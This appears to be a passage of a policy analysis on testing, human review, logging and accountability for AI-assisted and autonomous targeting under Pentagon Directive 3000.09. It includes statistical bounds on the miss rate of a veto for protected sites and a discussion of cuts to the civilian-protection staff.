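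The directive never mentions no-strike lists or protective emblems. It defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives, but it sets no maximum error rate. A senior official oversees the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but the directive gives no figures for them. The Pentagon repeatedly refused to tell DefenseScoop (2023) which weapons had gone through the review, so outsiders can't infer a standard from past approvals either.

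Some weapons must pass the tests but need no senior review, including those that defend ships and bases against equipment such as incoming missiles while an operator supervises. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The directive covers only weapons, so it probably excludes decision-support software such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system, which would bring such software under the directive.

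Operators and commanders must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase with no agreed definition. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the situation. The vagueness is reasonable for a policy covering everything from missile defence to loitering munitions, but it leaves testers without a pass/fail criterion.

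On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text is still the latest available.

The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Under that arrangement, an attack would go ahead if the supervisor noticed nothing, whereas today an officer, even an inattentive one, is supposed to approve it first.

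### Proposals for stricter tests

Just Security proposed in 2026 that the Pentagon's operational test office run pass/fail tests in which a targeting algorithm must not recommend a strike when a protective emblem is present. This is better than testing only whether a detector finds the emblem, because it also covers the software that acts on the detection. But an algorithm that never recommended a strike would pass, so the test also needs lawful targets and a limit on how many the algorithm may reject.

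The proposal doesn't specify a number of trials or an acceptable miss rate. Testers would also have to keep the pictures secret, because if developers trained the algorithm on them, it could pass by having learned those particular ambulances.

A second proposal in the same article would require each regional commander to confirm before deployment that the system had passed validation for local conditions and local aid groups. This would address the problem of software trained mostly on images of deserts being used in a wooded country. It would also record which commander had accepted the evidence, although a commander in a hurry could sign without reading it.

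Congress may write parts of this into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. It would make the existing review process legally required, set testing criteria, and require autonomous weapons to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon. Negotiators were still working on a final text in late November, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

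The Senate bill gives much of the work to the operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds. A legal duty to test thoroughly won't achieve much if the office can't afford the trials.

### How many trials it takes

Suppose a veto has a true miss rate of *p*, and testers show it *n* protected entities. If the trials are independent, the chance that it recognises all of them is

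(1 − *p*)^*n*.

Testers who see no misses can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives an upper bound of approximately

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

If the veto misses nothing in n trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true miss rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 30 trials without a miss, the true miss rate could still be about 10%. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials, and more if the veto misses anything.

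| Misses during the test | Trials to show a miss rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 299 | About 3,000 |
| One | 93 | 473 | About 4,740 |
| Two | 124 | 628 | About 6,290 |

A veto that only just meets the standard will usually fail the test. Even a veto with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a miss. To have a 90% chance, it would have to miss no more than about one protected entity in 28,000. Developers may call this unfair, and they can ask for a longer test that allows a few misses, which costs more but keeps the same standard.

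Repeating the test until the veto passes makes a pass weaker evidence. A veto that misses exactly 0.1% of protected entities has a 5% chance of passing each test by luck. After 14 tests, each with new pictures, the chance that it has passed at least once is just over half. Reviewers therefore need to see every test the developer ran, including the failures.

The trials also have to be independent. A three-minute video of one ambulance contains several thousand frames, but if the detector can't recognise that ambulance, it may fail on all of them. At worst, 3,000 pictures of 30 vehicles count as only 30 trials, which gives a bound of 10% instead of 0.1%.

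An army is unlikely to test the veto on 3,000 different real ambulances. The directive encourages simulation, which makes trials of that size practical and lets testers vary the light, the weather and the viewing angle. But a simulated red cross may be easier to recognise than a faded one on a muddy lorry. Testers could photograph a few hundred real vehicles and compare the veto's miss rate on them with its miss rate on the simulated ones. If it misses a much larger share of the real vehicles, the simulated trials are a poor guide to the real miss rate.

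### When a test result stops applying

The 3/*n* bound covers only conditions like those in the test. The table splits 3,000 trials without a miss into three groups.

| Conditions | Trials without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 2,700 | 0.1% |
| Night | 270 | 1.1% |
| Smoke or dust | 30 | About 10% |
| All together | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bottom row is correct for a weapon that meets the same mixture of conditions in use as in testing. A commander who sends it out only at night can rely on no better than 1.1%, and one who uses it over a burning city can rely on very little. This is the best argument for validating the weapon in each theatre. An enemy can make the problem worse by choosing to attack in conditions where the detector does badly, such as fog. Trials in random weather, however many there are, can't give a bound for conditions the enemy chooses.

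The test result also stops being valid when developers change the model. Retraining a neural network to recognise a new kind of tank can alter how it classifies ambulances, even if the ambulance pictures stay the same. The directive requires tests after each change to confirm that critical safety features still work. Rerunning the old test takes little effort and will reveal large losses in performance, but developers have by then seen its results and may have tuned the model to them, so a new set of pictures makes a fairer test.

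Software that correctly blocks attacks on every site in the old list will probably do so with a new one if the format is the same, but the new list's entries may be wrong and need their own test. Testers can draw 300 target records at random and have analysts establish what stands at each place today. If all 300 are right, fewer than about 1% of the records are likely to be wrong on that date. If 1% of sites change use each year and nobody updates the records, that upper bound rises to nearly 2% after a year.

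Testers can't find out which hospitals are missing from a no-strike list by sampling the list itself. They need a separate source, such as a health ministry's register or an aid group's own records. They could pick 300 clinics from that source and count how many are on the no-strike list. If clinics that never registered anywhere are missing from both, the result will overstate how complete the list is.

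### What a second check adds

If two independent checks each miss 5% of protected entities, together they miss 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. If both checks rely on the same faulty record, they miss the same entities, so together they still miss 5%.

Real checks usually fall between these cases. In the next table, each check misses 5% of protected entities. Some of those misses come from a wrong record that every check uses, and the rest are independent.

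| Share of entities missed because of the common record | Missed by two checks | Missed by three checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

Even a 1% error rate in the record the checks share cancels most of the benefit of a second check, and a third check of the same kind adds almost nothing. Correcting the record would prevent more mistakes, as would adding a check that doesn't use it, such as having someone who hasn't seen the target's label examine a recent photograph.

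Developers can't establish that checks are independent by testing each one separately and multiplying the results. They have to run the checks together and count how often all of them fail. Showing that a pair of checks misses fewer than 0.25% of protected entities takes about 1,200 trials in which the two never both miss one. Some trials should include deliberately wrong records, because a test database with no errors will make the checks look more independent than they are.

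### People who check a machine's advice

Armed forces often count a human reviewer as a separate safeguard. Experiments suggest that people's errors become much less independent of the machine's once they see what it recommends.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task. Some students had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and prompted them when something needed attention. The instruments were always right and in plain view. When the aid did not flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without an aid. When the aid's advice contradicted the instruments, students followed it about 65% of the time.

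*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, tested a task closer to targeting. Participants saw a rapid series of images, each marked as an enemy or civilian, then had to say how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. They changed it in most cases where the robot disagreed. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, no better than chance.

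This result weakens the case for a popular remedy, making reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's output. Holbrook's participants did this and still deferred to the machine. However, they had to rely on memory because they couldn't look at the picture again. An analyst who can zoom in on a building has better grounds for keeping their original judgment.

People's reliance on an AI system may also depend on how familiar they are with AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance appeared among those who knew a little and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introductory course could therefore make officers more trusting of the system,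 unless it also covered the system's failures.

Rare errors are also easy to miss. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for tools in images that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A reviewer of machine-generated targets is in a similar position if nearly every recommendation is correct, since approving them all will seem justified until one is wrong.

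None of these studies tested experienced targeting officers with real intelligence, so their percentages may not hold in a strike cell. Trained people may do better, but they work under pressures that volunteers don't face. The studies agree on the direction of the effect, which is consistent with the over-reliance on Maven that Pentagon investigators reported after the Minab strike.

Shoker and Dorsey, in *Testing the Limits*, cite reports that some Israeli soldiers had 20 seconds to validate each target from a list of 37,000. A reviewer can confirm in 20 seconds that a building is at the coordinates, but finding out who uses it would take a newer image, a map search or a telephone call. A review that short is best given no credit in a safety calculation until someone has measured which errors it catches.

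A headquarters with enough staff can spend more time checking each target. Shoker and Dorsey report that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Spending an hour on each would require 43 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The roughly 1,000 targets on the first day would have required 125 analysts, but planners could have spread that work over the preceding weeks.

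Shoker and Dorsey also argue that tests should cover the model, data, screen, operators, commanders and pace of work together. A model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do badly when officers have to process thousands of its outputs. Testers could run a planning exercise at wartime speed, plant some protected sites among the targets, and count how many reach the final strike list. They could then repeat the exercise with twice as much time per target to see how much difference the extra time makes.

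A headquarters could keep planting false targets after deployment, as some airports do by projecting images of weapons on to X-rays of real bags. This would measure how alert reviewers are and show them errors more often. The software would have to remove every planted target before anyone could attack it, and a fault in that step could be disastrous.

Telling reviewers how often the system errs may also help, though someone has to measure that rate first. In a simulated combat task that Wang, Jamieson and Hollands reported in 2009, people who had been told how reliable an identification aid was relied on it more appropriately than those who had not.

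### Logging and incident reports

A weapon's own log reveals some kinds of failure and not others.

| Event | Does the log reveal it? | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The veto blocks an attack on a protected site | Yes | Find out why anyone proposed the target, and correct its record |
| An officer overrides the veto | Yes | Compare the reason given with what was really there |
| The veto blocks a lawful attack | Only after someone checks the site | Correct the no-strike entry or the detector |
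| The veto misses a protected site | No | Investigate, using reports and images from outside the weapon |

The last kind matters most and is the hardest to find. If a weapon mistakes an ambulance for an army lorry, it will log a successful attack on a lorry. Investigators learn of the mistake only if relatives, journalists, aid groups or the attacker's own analysts report it. A command could avoid depending on such reports by reexamining a random sample of its attacks. If careful reviews of 300 attacks found no protected entity among the targets, then probably fewer than 1% of all the command's attacks targeted one.

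Such reviews need some independence from the people who carried out the attack. Wes Bryant, a former Air Force targeting specialist who worked on civilian protection at the Pentagon, told the American nonprofit newsroom ProPublica that every command first reacts to a report of civilian deaths by denying it.

Each log entry should include the model version, the list date, the confidence score, the time the reviewer took and the reason for any override. If reviewers override most vetoes within five seconds, they probably aren't reading them. The false alarm rate may be so high that they have learned to ignore vetoes, in which case disciplining the reviewers won't solve the problem.

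The Senate bill would create a central repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are especially useful because they reveal the same faults as fatal mistakes and happen more often. But commands will report few of them if every report leads to punishment. Aviation authorities have dealt with this by offering limited protection to crews who report their own errors. This would be harder to do for attacks on civilians, because some reports would describe crimes.

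Just Security proposes that Congress require the Pentagon to disclose whether targeting algorithms were involved in each case of civilian harm, and if so which ones and when, even if they only supported a human decision. At present outsiders often can't tell whether software contributed, as in the arguments over Maven and Minab. The Pentagon could object that technical details would help an enemy fool the software, but it could disclose publicly that an algorithm was involved and give those details to Congress in secret.

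The number of civilians killed isn't enough to measure how often forces misidentify targets. The Pentagon has acknowledged that its operations killed 153 civilians in 2025, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). That count excludes its strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. The Pentagon would also have to publish the number of attacks and say which deaths resulted from misidentification.

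After finding a mistake, staff should correct the authoritative record and every copy, then search for other entries with the same fault. If one former barracks has become a school, they should check other former barracks. They can send out a new no-strike entry at once, but a retrained model needs another test before release because retraining may have introduced new errors. The directive requires both quick reprogramming and testing after changes, and commanders will sometimes have to restrict the weapon's use while they wait for testing.

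### Who answers for a failure

A defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that responsibility lies with the human operator and the chain of command, not the software. The official is right about the software, which can't stand trial or pay compensation. The official also said that Directive 3000.09 maintains that a human operator has always been "in the loop", but the directive's 2023 text provides a way to approve autonomous weapons, which don't need an operator to approve each attack.

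Responsibility is harder to assign when several people each made a reasonable decision. In Just Security's example, a commander sends a swarm of drones to attack a formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, so the drones search for individual tanks and attack an unlawful target. It's unclear whether the commander, who approved an attack on the formation, is responsible for that attack.

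The state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, whether a mistake came from an officer or a program. Convicting an individual of a war crime generally requires proof of intent or something close to it, and an officer who trusted a badly tested system may have had neither. Disciplinary rules can cover negligence, but it would be unfair to punish a reviewer who had 20 seconds and no information about the system's error rate while ignoring whoever decided how fast reviews had to be done.

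A more workable arrangement would name someone for each step before the weapon enters service. One person would be responsible for the accuracy of the list, another for accepting the test results, and the regional commander for deciding that those results apply locally. The officer who overrides a veto would be responsible for that decision. Investigators could then ask each of them what they knew and whether they did their part, instead of starting with the last person to operate the weapon.

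### The American civilian-protection staff

The United States had begun building an organisation to do much of this work. Congress ordered a policy on civilian harm in 2019, the Pentagon adopted an action plan in 2022, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence opened in 2023. Around 200 people worked on the programme, some at the centre and others in the regional commands. Before a campaign, they were supposed to map where civilians lived and moved, and to check and update the no-strike list. After a strike, they were supposed to assess reports of harm and use the lessons in training.

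Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled senior commanders in early 2025 about cutting the civilian-protection programme. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that he offered them three options: cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small central office, or closing the programme. Nine commanders chose the first, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three. Central Command asked to keep all 16 of its civilian-protection staff and warned, about a year before the war with Iran, that cuts would increase the risk of "target misidentification".

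Hegseth made deeper cuts than any of the commanders had recommended. Former staff told ProPublica in March 2026 that about 90% of the mission was gone. ProPublica reported that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, although the command later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. The centre went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that a database of civilian-harm records was also scrapped, and that officials say the remaining staff may not investigate major incidents such as Minab. Without those records, it is much harder to spot a fault that recurs in different commands.

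The centre has turned to software for some of the work. According to Shoker and Dorsey, it developed a map layer for Maven that shows the civilian environment, and an AI assistant that reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about that environment by 97% in an Army exercise. The time saved could greatly help a team of nine, but the figure measures only speed, and nobody has published how many schools or clinics the assistant missed.

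The Pentagon's inspector general reported in May 2026 that the department had not fully implemented any of the required measures, according to The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026). Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* says the inspector general found breaches of Pentagon policy and federal law. The Pentagon says it remains committed to its responsibilities and considers civilian protection in all phases of planning. In September, however, the United States sent no delegation to a Brussels meeting of the international group on civilian harm that it had co-founded, according to ProPublica's *Empty Seat*.

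Critics of the programme argued that the law and existing targeting rules already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. Former staff say the programme would almost certainly have saved lives. The evidence supports their general claim, because checking lists takes people and most of those people have left. It is weaker for any particular strike, since the school in Minab remained listed as a military site throughout the programme's best-staffed years.

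The Pentagon was considering a partial restoration of its civilian protection program by the end of August 2026, Megan Rose of ProPublica said in a radio interview (Fadel, 2026, *Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program*). It does not seem to have announced publicly since then how many posts would return or whether the new staff would be allowed to investigate strikes.
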